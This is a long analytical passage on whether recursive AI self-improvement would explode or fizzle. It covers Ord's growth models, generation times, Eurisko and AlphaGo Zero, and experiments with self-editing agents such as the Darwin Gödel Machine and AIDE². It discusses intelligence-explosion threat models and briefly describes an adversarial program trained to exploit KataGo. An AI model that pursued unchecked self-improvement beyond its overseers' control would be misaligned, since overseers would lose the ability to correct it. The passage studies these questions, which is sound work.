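The entry also includes Yudkowsky's comments on the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. He said that a three-to-two win for either side would be the most surprising result, because an AI spends little time near human level as it goes from far worse to far better. AlphaGo won four to one. The result is some evidence that the range of human skill in Go is narrow, but it has little bearing on recursion. Human engineers built AlphaGo and chose when to hold the match, and a program can pass quickly through the human range no matter how its makers improve it.

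Under the equation above, the window for recursive growth looks much wider than the nuclear pile suggests. If *k* = 1 per year, how long does *A* take to rise from 1 to 1,000?

| Growth exponent | Time for A to rise from 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 61 years |
| p = 0.8 | 15 years |
| p = 1 | 6.9 years |
| p = 1.2 | 3.7 years |
| p = 1.5 | 1.9 years |

None of these processes fizzles, and people would have time to notice all of them, but not always time to do much about them. If *k* were 1 per day instead, the slowest would take two months and the fastest two days, so the speed constant matters at least as much as the exponent. *k* starts at a human pace because the loop starts with human researchers and human-built laboratories. Yudkowsky could reply that nothing ties *k* to human timescales once machines do the work, but the AI would still have to speed it up from that starting pace.

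*Why AI may not foom* similarly argues that exponential growth need not be frightening, since bank balances and rabbit populations grow exponentially and people manage both. In its example, an AI matches the whole AI research community in 2080, after 80 years of research. If the AI adds one year's worth of progress per year to the existing 80, it grows at little more than 1% a year, and its software would need over half a century to double in quality. The calculation measures software quality in years of human research, which is a strange unit, and it keeps the hardware fixed, although in the post's own model ten times the hardware would make progress ten times as fast. The calculation does show that matching human researchers would not by itself produce an explosion.

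The post also describes a bottleneck. If a programmer spends 5% of the working day looking through code, a tool that makes this instant will speed the programmer up by only about 5%. In the same way, if an AI's intelligence comes from many separate parts, a huge improvement in one of them may improve the whole only slightly. To become ten times as fast, the AI would have to speed up nearly everything that takes it time. A commenter adds that efficiency has a ceiling, so a program already 25% as efficient as possible can double its efficiency only twice.

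Another commenter calls it "horrifically bad" to use such equations as if they meant something. The commenter argues that Yudkowsky's original point was only that we have no reason in advance to expect an AI to improve slowly enough for people to react. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it gives us less reason to expect an explosion, since an unknown rate may not be extreme.

Another reply is that growth will be explosive but will not start suddenly. *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020) begins with an equation from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In it, the growth rate of intelligence *I* equals the effort applied to improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. If people supply a constant effort *c*, then dI/dt = cI, and growth is exponential. Once the system adds its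 own intelligence to the effort, dI/dt = (c + I)I, and *I* becomes infinite in finite time.

In Bostrom's version, the system starts to contribute all at once. The post makes the contribution gradual, following the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that AI will speed up AI research slightly, then somewhat, before it speeds it up greatly. The post therefore multiplies the system's contribution by a fraction that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as *I* increases, which makes growth leave the old trend earlier and more gently. With one choice of settings, scaled to a world economy that now doubles every 23 years, the gradual version produces a doubling in nine years, then in four, then in about one. The sudden version produces two 23-year doublings, followed without warning by one of about a year.

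The wiki entry cites this post as a possible argument against the narrow window, because its model produces a continuous takeoff for a wide range of settings. But the fraction always ends up at 1, and from then on the *I*² term dominates, so every curve with any self-improvement still explodes. The model is an argument against expecting an explosion without warning, but it doesn't settle whether an explosion will happen.

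It also depends on Bostrom's assumption about recalcitrance, which Thorstad disputes. According to a summary of his paper, he argues that hardware has improved enormously over fifty years while the resulting gains in intelligence have diminished. That would mean recalcitrance has been rising.

The value of *p* also depends on the scale used to measure ability. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen at a roughly steady rate. The rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, based on a player's odds of winning, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Changing the scale therefore changes *p* from 0 to 1 for the same programs. "Fizzle" and "explode" need a definition that does not depend on the scale, and Ord provides one for the most extreme case.

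### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any value of *p* above 1 makes *A* infinite in finite time, so it is easy to assume that growth faster than every exponential must always do this. Ord shows that it need not. Let dA/dt = f(A), where *f* can be any positive function. Each small gain d*A* takes time d*A*/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting point A₀ to infinity is

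t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this total is finite, *A* becomes infinite at time *t\**, and mathematicians call that point a singularity.

If f(A) = A log(A) and *A* starts at *e* (about 2.7), the solution is e^(e^t), which is about 15 at *t* = 1, about 1,600 at *t* = 2 and over 500 million at *t* = 3. *A* eventually outgrows every exponential, but it is finite at every moment. Its doubling times fall roughly as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of these fractions grows without limit. For *p* = 1.5, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so their sum converges to 2.

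Ord thinks such a function could arise if each of *A* AI researchers became slightly more productive as the community grew, with individual productivity proportional to log(*A*). He admits that in continuous equations this kind of growth occurs only under a narrow range of conditions, so small changes in the difficulty of research could lead to a different kind of growth.

His definition of explosive growth is less sensitive to scale than *p* is. If *A* becomes infinite at a certain time, so does log(*A*), so people using either scale will agree that there is a singularity, though they may disagree about whether growth is exponential.

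Even when a measure of a machine's performance truly becomes infinite, the machine need not be infinitely intelligent. Ord's example is the average time between failures, which becomes infinite when a machine reaches 100% reliability.

### Generation time

Real improvement comes in rounds, whereas a differential equation treats feedback as instantaneous. In each round, an AI has to find a better design, and someone or something has to build and train the new system before it can start work. Ord calls the time for one full round the *generation time*, and it matters more than the size of the gains.

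If ability *A* follows the equation dA/dt = A², starting at 1 with time in months, it becomes infinite after one month. If the system instead gains A² in a single step at the end of each month, *A* is only 2 after one month. It then goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth still outpaces every exponential, but *A* never reaches infinity, because after any finite number of months the system has completed a finite number of monthly steps, each adding a finite amount.

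Infinite growth therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord proves that a process made of such rounds has a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times have a finite sum.
- Ability grows without limit as the rounds continue.

A singularity requires the generation time to fall towards zero fast enough that the total time is finite. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* months, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies ability by an astronomical number. If it takes 1/*n*^1.01 months, the total time is finite. Adding only 1/*n* to ability each round is then enough for a singularity, because the sum of those additions grows without limit.

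Yudkowsky's engineers meet both conditions. So does an earlier version by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 considered doublings that take two years, then one, then half a year, and so on, reaching infinity after four years. But suppose that no round can take less than a month, perhaps because each new chip needs that long in the factory. The loop then follows Yudkowsky's schedule for five rounds, and every later round takes one month.

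| Doubling | Months it takes with no minimum | Total months | Months it takes with a one-month minimum | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 9 | 27 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 31.5 | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 33.75 | 2.25 | 33.75 |
| 5 | 1.125 | 34.875 | 1.125 | 34.875 |
| 6 | 0.5625 | 35.4375 | 1 | 35.875 |
| 7 | 0.28125 | 35.71875 | 1 | 36.875 |

The two processes are identical for almost 35 months. Then one becomes infinite at month 36, while the other settles into exponential growth, with twelve doublings a year multiplying ability by 4,096. By month 48, the second system's ability has doubled 18 times and is over 260,000 times what it was at the start. If the minimum round were six months instead, the same loop would only quadruple ability each year. The minimum length of a round therefore matters a great deal, even to someone who doubts that growth could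 become infinite.

In this example, each round doubles ability, so the generation time and the doubling time are the same. But in the loop that went from 42 to 1,806 in a month, the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at one month. A falling doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential, but a singularity requires the rounds themselves to get shorter.

Ord thinks the generation time is very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and designing a better way to train a large model takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the ordinary software that directs a model's work, in seconds. But a loop that improved only the scaffold would probably soon run out of gains, because the model would stay the same.

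In his sketch of how an explosion might then go, AI first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds of improvement get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the rounds can get no shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, provided each round still improves ability by the same proportion. Finally, the system approaches a ceiling and levels off. This ceiling could be below perfect intelligence, since the training data, the type of chip, or the limits of neural networks could each stop the process at a different level.

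This weakens the fizzle-or-explode argument, since a process can grow explosively for a time and then slow to a steady rate well before it reaches any ceiling. It is less reassuring about speed, because the explosive phase could still take AI far beyond human ability, which is all an intelligence explosion requires.

It also makes an explosion hard to recognise from early data. If an AI's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but ability would never become infinite if the pattern continued. Ord shows that no set of measurements is enough to tell whether growth will become explosive without an assumption about what comes later, because slow growth can give way to much faster growth. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models.

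AI research could become dangerously fast without a new growth curve. Ord notes that if AI made the research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the old human pace.

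## Borderline cases: compilers, Eurisko, Go programs and self-rewriting agents

The test Yudkowsky applied to bonds can also sort harder cases. The improver gets a sudden boost from outside, and we measure how fast it improves afterwards. A faster computer might raise a research team's pace to a new level, where it stays. Recursion is strong only if the rate keeps rising because of what the boost produced.

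### The boost test at Intel

Yudkowsky's imaginary engineers, who run on the chips they design, pass this test easily. He guessed that Intel's real engineers, who only use computers, would gain very little from machines ten years ahead of their own.

A reader who had worked at Intel for years, two of them in process engineering, replied that this guess was wrong. The reader said that more computing power speeds up progress at Intel, probably close to linearly. Engineers there simulate their designs heavily, so with computers from ten years ahead, a design cycle might run hundreds of times faster. Yudkowsky said he had had no idea that Intel depended so much on physical simulation.

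But the same reader did not expect the number of transistors on a chip to rise nearly that fast. That number depends on manufacturing, which needs many physical experiments that faster computers can't speed up. Design cycles had also stayed about the same length for years, because chips had become hundreds of times more complex and designing them used up the extra computing power. Intel's loop was much stronger than Yudkowsky had thought, but a large part of its effect was to keep the company from slowing down.

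Hanson had complained that "recursive" could mean either a loop of causes or accelerating growth, and Intel plainly had the loop. Yudkowsky answered that recursion is a matter of degree, and that the question was whether much better or worse computers would change Intel's progress tremendously or only by a small fraction. Hanson said he didn't know how to draw a line between the two, or how anyone could outside a very simple model. He was right that the test gives only a degree, but experimenters can measure that degree, and several teams did so in 2026.

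### Compilers and Eurisko

A compiler translates a program from the language people write into instructions a machine can run. An optimising compiler also makes the translated program faster. Programmers can write such a compiler in the language it translates and then run it on itself. The first pass produces a faster compiler, but a second pass gains nothing more. An optimising compiler must not change what a program does, so the faster compiler applies the same optimisations as the original.

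Yudkowsky noticed an exception for compilers that have more possible optimisations than they have time to check. A faster version of such a compiler can check more of them before it has to stop. In his example, the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, the second brings the total to 24% and the third to 24.8%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so the total never passes 25%.

The boost test shows how weak this loop is. If the compiler runs at *s* times its original speed, the next version runs at 1 + 0.2*s* times the original speed. Suppose a programmer tunes a copy by hand until it runs at 2.5 times the original speed, then has it compile the original source code. Its output runs at 1.5 times the original speed, the version after that at 1.3 and the next at 1.26, falling back towards 1.25. Yudkowsky admitted that the straight-line formula is unrealistic, but real compilers behave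 in much the same way. A commenter mentioned that Microsoft's C++ compiler could use data from runs of a program to guide its optimisations, and called the speed-ups from such methods worthwhile but modest.

Eurisko is a harder case because it could change the way it searched. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, built it in the 1980s. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to design electronic circuits and to plan fleets for a war game called Traveller, where it became champion without having played a human before. Some heuristics could suggest new ones and could work on any rule in the system, including themselves. For example, Eurisko started with the advice to investigate extreme cases and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. By Lenat's account, most of the thinking that went into Eurisko was about how to write rules that could usefully change themselves without breaking.

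Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that Eurisko was, in one important sense, more recursive than either human beings or natural selection. It still stalled because its improvements didn't lead to enough further improvements, even though Lenat, whose mind was far more capable than the program, helped it prune its heuristics.

Yudkowsky thought that Eurisko lacked insight. In his view, its changes were either blind or the product of simple rules, while a person can use abstract understanding to skip most of the bad options. Lenat thought the program knew too little, and he later spent decades on Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky considered this a waste of Lenat's life, and a commenter told him that he should at least say why Lenat's theory was wrong. If Lenat was right, a program with the same loop and a large library of knowledge might have gone further. Under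 either explanation, being able to rewrite all of its own rules was not enough for Eurisko to produce an intelligence explosion.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero, which Google's laboratory DeepMind announced in 2017, started with the rules of Go and no human games. At its centre is one neural network. Given a board position, the network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates who is winning. Training repeats three steps:

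1. The program looks ahead from the current position, using the network to decide which lines of play to explore. This search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone.
2. The program plays whole games against itself with the moves that the search finds.
3. The learning algorithm adjusts the network so that it comes closer to the search's choices and predicts the winners more accurately.

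The adjusted network guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from, so there is real feedback. But the rules, the search method, the size of the network and the learning algorithm stay as the programmers left them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Hyperagents* that in self-play generally, the players improve while the algorithm that trains them remains fixed and human-designed.

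The program ran on four of Google's specialised chips and reached a superhuman level in three days, after playing almost five million games. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. It overtook the version that beat Lee Sedol after about 36 hours, and after three days it defeated that version by 100 games to none. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, and it beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier program, by 89 games to 11. The rating climbed very steeply over the first day or two and then flattened, so the later weeks added far less.

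The boost test here would be to replace the network in a day-old run with one from a week-old run. The practice games would improve at once, giving the program better examples to learn from. But it would presumably just continue along the week-old run's curve and flatten at the same height, six days sooner.

Mastering Go also does not help the learning algorithm with its next game. By the end of 2017 DeepMind had used the same method to master chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but it had to train a new network from scratch each time. AlphaGo Zero is a clear case of applied intelligence if the improver is the learning algorithm. If the improver is the whole program while it is learning Go, it does get better, but the returns soon run out.

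### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he argued that Go programs had gone in two years from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing all of them, only because engineers had improved and simplified the design. He did not claim that the program had recursively improved itself, but wrote that this progress showed "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

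The remark supports his view that AI can advance very fast. It is also a reminder that speed alone doesn't prove recursion.

Yudkowsky also argued that people had built up Go theory over centuries and taught it to children from an early age, yet AlphaGo Zero used none of it and played better. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's view, doing well in any one field should have required a great store of such knowledge, which would have prevented sudden gains across many fields. It should also have required components from many companies, but a single laboratory had pulled ahead with a simpler design than before. Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, and replied that people had the same closed system and still needed centuries. That is true, but the five million games suggest that much of the difference was in how fast the program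 could practise.

Hanson replied that the question was whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world at a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer scientists have long had simple, general tools that outperform people at narrow jobs. Software sorts lists far better than any human, and linear regression, which fits a line to data, predicts better than people in many fields. Hanson counted AlphaGo Zero as one more tool of this kind. Most software solves problems by combining many tools, and the hard part is usually managing the complexity. He thought human-level AI would need the same complexity and, at past rates of progress, might take centuries. When a commenter complained that he was treating AlphaGo Zero as almost no evidence, he replied that he was treating it as the difference between having *N* such tools and having *N* + 1.

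Hanson was right about AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go. His wider forecast looks much worse now, because the self-editing agents of 2025 and 2026 run on language models, and a single model can repair software, grade mathematics and judge research papers. But language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so their breadth comes partly from the accumulated knowledge that Yudkowsky had disparaged.

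### Rivals inside and outside the game

The programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), objects to generalizing from Go to the real world. A Go board is far too small to contain a computer that plays Go. The program has an opponent, but the opponent's machinery is outside the game, and the rules stay just as simple however strong the players become. The real world contains other computers, some of which may be predicting what you will do.

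Hotz gives the example of a plan to train a large model on every past share price, make a fortune in the stock market within a week, and spend it on more computers to train a better model. Hedge funds already try this, and most of the people who run them aren't billionaires. A model of the market has to include all the other models trading in it, so Hotz thinks the plan works only for someone with more computing power than the rest of the market combined. He therefore expects no FOOM unless one party gains a majority of the world's computing power, or discovers a trick that nobody else finds and that makes its computers vastly more efficient.

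This argument is more about beating rivals than about improving. Rival funds can take away a trading program's profits, but they can't stop an AI in its own laboratory from designing a better AI. Hotz has a separate reason to expect the AI's progress to slow down: the easy tricks are found first, and each later one takes more work to find.

Even in Go, outside opponents exposed weaknesses that self-play had missed. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned by self-play. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can beat the new program. Its best tactic was to let KataGo form a ring around some stones, then surround the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the tactic and in 2023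 won 14 of 15 games against a top program without computer help during play.

KataGo had played millions of games, but nearly all were against versions of itself, which were unlikely to play so oddly. A self-play rating measures strength against that kind of opponent, so the program may still be far from perfect play when its rating levels off.

### Agents that edit their own code

Most AI agents consist of a language model and a scaffold of ordinary code. Language models can write code, so an agent can rewrite its own scaffold. Many groups have built systems that do this, and nearly all describe the result as self-improvement.

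Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey from November 2026, sort these systems by two questions. The first is what improves: a single answer, the model, the scaffold, the environment in which the agent practises, or the improver. Liu and colleagues use "improver" for whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies the changes. The second is who drives the improvement, meaning where the feedback comes from. It may come from people, from measurable results such as software tests, from AI judges, or from methods of judging that also change over time. They write one round as

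X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾)

where *X* is the thing being improved, *I* is the improver, Φ is the feedback and *k* counts the rounds. In most systems *X* changes every round and *I* never does. Recursive self-improvement needs changes to *I* that make it better at producing later changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), another survey, reports a similar criticism: current systems hard-code the procedure for improving and let only its object vary, which makes them rigid where they most need to be flexible.

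AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, fits this criticism. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores code. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from a database, has language models propose modifications, scores the results, and adds the best correct ones to the database. It also keeps some variety so the search doesn't settle on one approach too early. This improves the code, but the search procedure stays fixed, as *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out.

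The code AlphaEvolve improves can still speed up AI development. AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models, and Google DeepMind reported that it had made one important step in training those models 23% faster, which cut the total training time by about 1%. Its work therefore does feed back into the models it runs on, but only slightly. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%, and the later ones would probably be harder to find.

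People also remain involved in such loops, especially when progress stalls. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a project in the style of AlphaEvolve to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. Agents wrote and revised the kernels, while people set the goal, built the tests and decided which results to accept. When the agents stopped making progress, people restarted it by switching between GPT and Claude models, having agents debate one another, or changing the part of the code they worked on.

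STOP is a simpler system in which the improver does revise itself. It is a program that improves other programs, and its makers gave it its own code as input, while the underlying language model stayed the same. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with a weaker model. This difference fits Yudkowsky's diagnosis of Eurisko, that a loop needs a way to identify which changes are worth trying. It fits Lenat's too, since GPT-4 also knows more than weaker models.

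### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing.

The system starts with a deliberately simple coding agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only two tools. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The language model and the rules for choosing parents never change.

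The first agent solved 20% of the test problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50%, an average gain of less than half a percentage point per round. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, which is why it helps to keep weaker agents in an archive. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view only selected lines of a file, to replace exact pieces of text, and to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best.

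To test whether better agents also made better editors, the team repeated the run with the original agent doing all the editing. Scores rose in the early rounds, but the gains soon tapered off. The full system kept improving for longer, so some of its gains must have helped it find further ones.

The feedback was real, but the experiment doesn't show how far it would go. The starting agent was so bare that there were plenty of easy improvements to make, and the best agent at the end was only about as good as the best open-source agent designed by people. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains. They also assume that an agent that is better at coding problems is better at modifying itself. This is reasonable when the agent's job is coding, but an agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

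The improvements didn't depend much on the model that had found them. When the team switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. A company that regularly trains new models could therefore keep its scaffold improvements and add each new model's gains to them.

### Does the improver get better?

Three projects in 2026 ran a laboratory version of the boost test by comparing an original improver with a revised one.

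The first came from some of the same people as the Darwin Gödel Machine. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does tasks and another that edits both parts, so the editor can rewrite itself. Zhang and colleagues had hyperagents predict which research papers a conference would accept and design reward functions for training simulated robots. On papers the agents had not seen, the score rose from 0 to 0.71. In runs where the original editor did all the editing, the score typically stayed at 0. The team then gave evolved editors the unfamiliar job of producing agents that grade Olympiad mathematics. They kept the editors fixed for 50 rounds and measured how much the graders improved. In a separate experiment, they let the editors keep changing for 200 rounds.

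The second is Weco AI's AIDE². *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an outer agent that rewrites an inner agent, which works on machine-scored tasks from AI research. In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The first two accepted rewrites came within six steps, and the other five took 79 more. In two further runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites.

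The engineers built the outer agent used in these runs, and it stayed the same throughout. The team therefore ran what it calls an ignition test, which put one of the rewritten agents in charge of the rewriting and compared it with the engineers' agent, giving each agent three runs of 50 steps.

The third system, MetaRSI-v1, can change its training data, its scaffold or the model's weights. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026, *MetaRSI / RSI2*) also let it revise its policy for choosing among these changes. Each full cycle of changes is called a term. Liu and colleagues report a comparison of the revised policy with the old one, using the same starting system and budget.

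| System | What the team measured | Original improver | Revised improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | Gain in grading score over 50 rounds, editor frozen | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Hyperagents | Grading score after 200 rounds, editor free to change | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| AIDE² | Average grade after 50 steps | 0.782 | 0.780 |
| MetaRSI-v1 | Points gained in the second term | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| MetaRSI-v1 | Points gained over five terms | 20.7 | 26.2 |

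The frozen hyperagent editors had become better at making improvements. Moving only the editor to the new job gave a gain of 0.62, while moving only the part that does tasks gave 0.10. Among other things, the evolved editors kept records of which changes had helped and notes on past mistakes. The contrast looks larger than it is, because the original grader scored 0 just for giving its answers in the wrong format.

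But after 200 rounds, the hyperagents that began with the original editor had almost caught up, and the difference was not statistically significant. The evolved editor had provided a head start. It may also have provided a lasting advantage that a ceiling on the task hid, since higher scores are harder to raise. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

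In AIDE², the rewritten agent tied with the engineers' agent. It got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, against about 40 for the engineers' agent, but individual runs varied so much that the team calls the result inconclusive. The rewrites were still useful. They carried over to weather forecasting, which none of the practice tasks had involved, and they cut the length of a typical prompt by a factor of between seven and fifty. One of the main changes was a new rule for dividing effort among strategies. It relies on a method that computer scientists had published by 2002, so the agent got better at research partly by applying existing knowledge.

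MetaRSI-v1 comes closest to passing the boost test. In the second term, it gained almost 50% more with the revised policy than with the original, and after five terms the revised policy was 5.5 points ahead. This comparison leaves out the resources used to revise the policy, which are counted separately. The revised policy produced larger gains in each term, but the gains shrank from term to term with both policies. Some decline is inevitable because a benchmark has a maximum score, and the same improver might do better where there is more room to improve.

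### What the loops can check

All of these systems depend on reliable feedback that takes little effort to get. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% improve against a target that a machine can check automatically, such as a software test or an answer key. They also looked for working loops in 22 subject areas and found 55. In all but two, the subject's main benchmark relies on a test, a simulation or an attempt to reproduce a known result. They added 33 of the loops to their count in August 2026, none of which was in a subject where experts have to judge the work or someone has to carry out a laboratory procedure.

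No program can quickly check whether a new interpretation of a treaty is better than the old one, so an agent can't try a hundred versions of itself overnight and keep the best. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since models do about as well on tests of law, history and economics as on tests of many subjects where self-improvement loops work.

Some results in AI research are fairly easy to score automatically. A program can measure whether a model trains faster or makes fewer errors, and AIDE² improved against this kind of score. Research also includes harder judgements, such as which problem deserves a year of work, and nobody has built a self-improvement loop that scores those.

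Checking a rewrite takes a lot of resources even when a machine can do it. AIDE² made about one proposal every two hours, and testing a rewrite took far more resources than writing it. The scores are also noisy, so the system can accept a bad rewrite by luck, and every later rewrite then builds on it. The team could not do enough repeated runs to settle its ignition test. A more capable outer agent would waste fewer proposals, but testing them would still take a lot of resources unless it also found a more efficient method.

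## Whether human history was an explosion or an accumulation

The self-editing agents of 2025 and 2026 have run for only days or weeks, while people have been improving their tools and methods for hundreds of thousands of years. Those who expect an intelligence explosion and those who doubt it therefore both look to human history for evidence. Some credit human progress to better brains. They argue that humans and chimpanzees have similar brains but vastly different abilities, so a modest improvement in a mind must greatly increase what it can do. Others credit culture, the knowledge that people pass on and combine. They point out that people went from stone tools to the Moon over tens of thousands of years in which their brains hardly changed.

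### What growing brains imply

The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky thought it important that this number is so small. Human intelligence apparently didn't require a hundred times as much computing power as a chimpanzee's, or a thousand times as many genes. Evolution also didn't slow down as brains got better. The step from *Homo erectus*, an early human species, to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it.

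Natural selection is also a poor way to design things. It keeps small random changes that help, without any insight into why they help. Yudkowsky argued that if such a crude process kept finding improvements all the way up to the human level, a designer with real insight should find many more.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, another post from 2008, Yudkowsky guessed that only one line of apes got so far because one change led to another. Modelling other apes may have helped our ancestors to model themselves, which helped with language. Language may then have led to politics, which rewarded anyone who could outwit a rival. Selection could have worked at a constant pace throughout and still produced what looks like a leap.

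In 2013 Yudkowsky added an argument from economics:

1. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which the body could spend on something else, such as the immune system. Evolution tends towards a balance in which a little more energy would do equal good in either place.
2. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19%.
3. If extra thinking were of little use, the species would do best to keep the saving, and its brain would shrink.
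4. Our ancestors' brains instead grew about fourfold while their design was improving.
5. Better designs must therefore have made extra brain tissue more valuable.

In what economists call the Jevons paradox, people may spend more on lighting when lamps become more efficient, because each dollar buys more light.

This is good evidence against the idea that every small gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. But it doesn't show how large the returns were, as Yudkowsky admits, and it measures them in surviving offspring. A slightly cleverer hominid may have had many more children by outwitting slightly duller rivals or attracting better mates. An AI trying to improve a chip gets no such benefit from being slightly cleverer than another AI. Neanderthals may also have had larger brains than people do now, which suggests that extra size had stopped being a net advantage.

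Another possibility is that evolution worked much harder on brains in the last two million years, so that the large gains took a large effort. Yudkowsky agrees that selection on brains probably intensified, but thinks the returns can't have fallen very far. If a mutation raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s*, it has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population. In a population of *N*, this takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. For a population of 500,000:

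| Advantage | Chance of spreading | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 |

At 25 years per generation, the first mutation takes about 22,000 years to spread and the last takes over two million. Many mutations can spread at once, but if each had brought only a hundredth of the earlier advantage, most would have vanished and the rest would hardly have had time to spread. But the formula measures advantage in offspring, not cognitive ability, so small cognitive gains may still have brought large reproductive advantages.

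Yudkowsky also thinks that if returns had been shrinking, other species should nearly have caught up with us. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none is far more poisonous than all the others. But culture would explain our lead just as well. The first species to build up knowledge over generations would have pulled ahead of relatives with similar brains, and could have taken their land.

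### Knowledge that outlives its discoverers

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) separates intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using things like tools. Human intelligence has not changed much, so the growth of technology is mostly growth in techne.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that this growth came less from individual cleverness than from a "collective brain", in which each generation copies the best of what the last one knew and adds a little. He emphasizes an experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), who gave the same tests to about a hundred chimpanzees and a hundred children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but were far better at copying a solution someone had shown them.

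Henrich's best-known case is Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, leaving a population of perhaps 4,000. Their descendants gave up bone tools and fitted cold-weather clothing, and stopped catching fish, while people on the mainland kept or improved such skills. The islanders' brains were no different. In 2004 Henrich proposed that there were simply too few of them, and he gave a model of how this could happen. Everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most do worse than their teacher, but a few do better by luck or talent. On average, the skill of the best person changes in each generation by

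β(0.577 + ln *N*) − α

where *N* is the number of learners, α is how much a typical learner loses in copying, and β is how widely the learners vary. If α is 7 times β, a group needs about 620 learners to keep the skill. If the skill is harder to copy and α is 10 times β, it needs about 12,400. A population of 4,000 would therefore keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

Other researchers dispute the Tasmanian case. The islanders may have given up fishing because seals and shellfish fed them better. Comparisons of societies elsewhere have not always found that larger populations have more complex tools. The model still shows how a group can gain or lose abilities without any change in its members' brains.

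Katja Grace, who wrote the blog post about a modern person in the year 1200, asks how the world can have complicated technology when most people don't know how it works. A large part of her answer is that people specialise, so a few people understand each machine and everyone else can use it.

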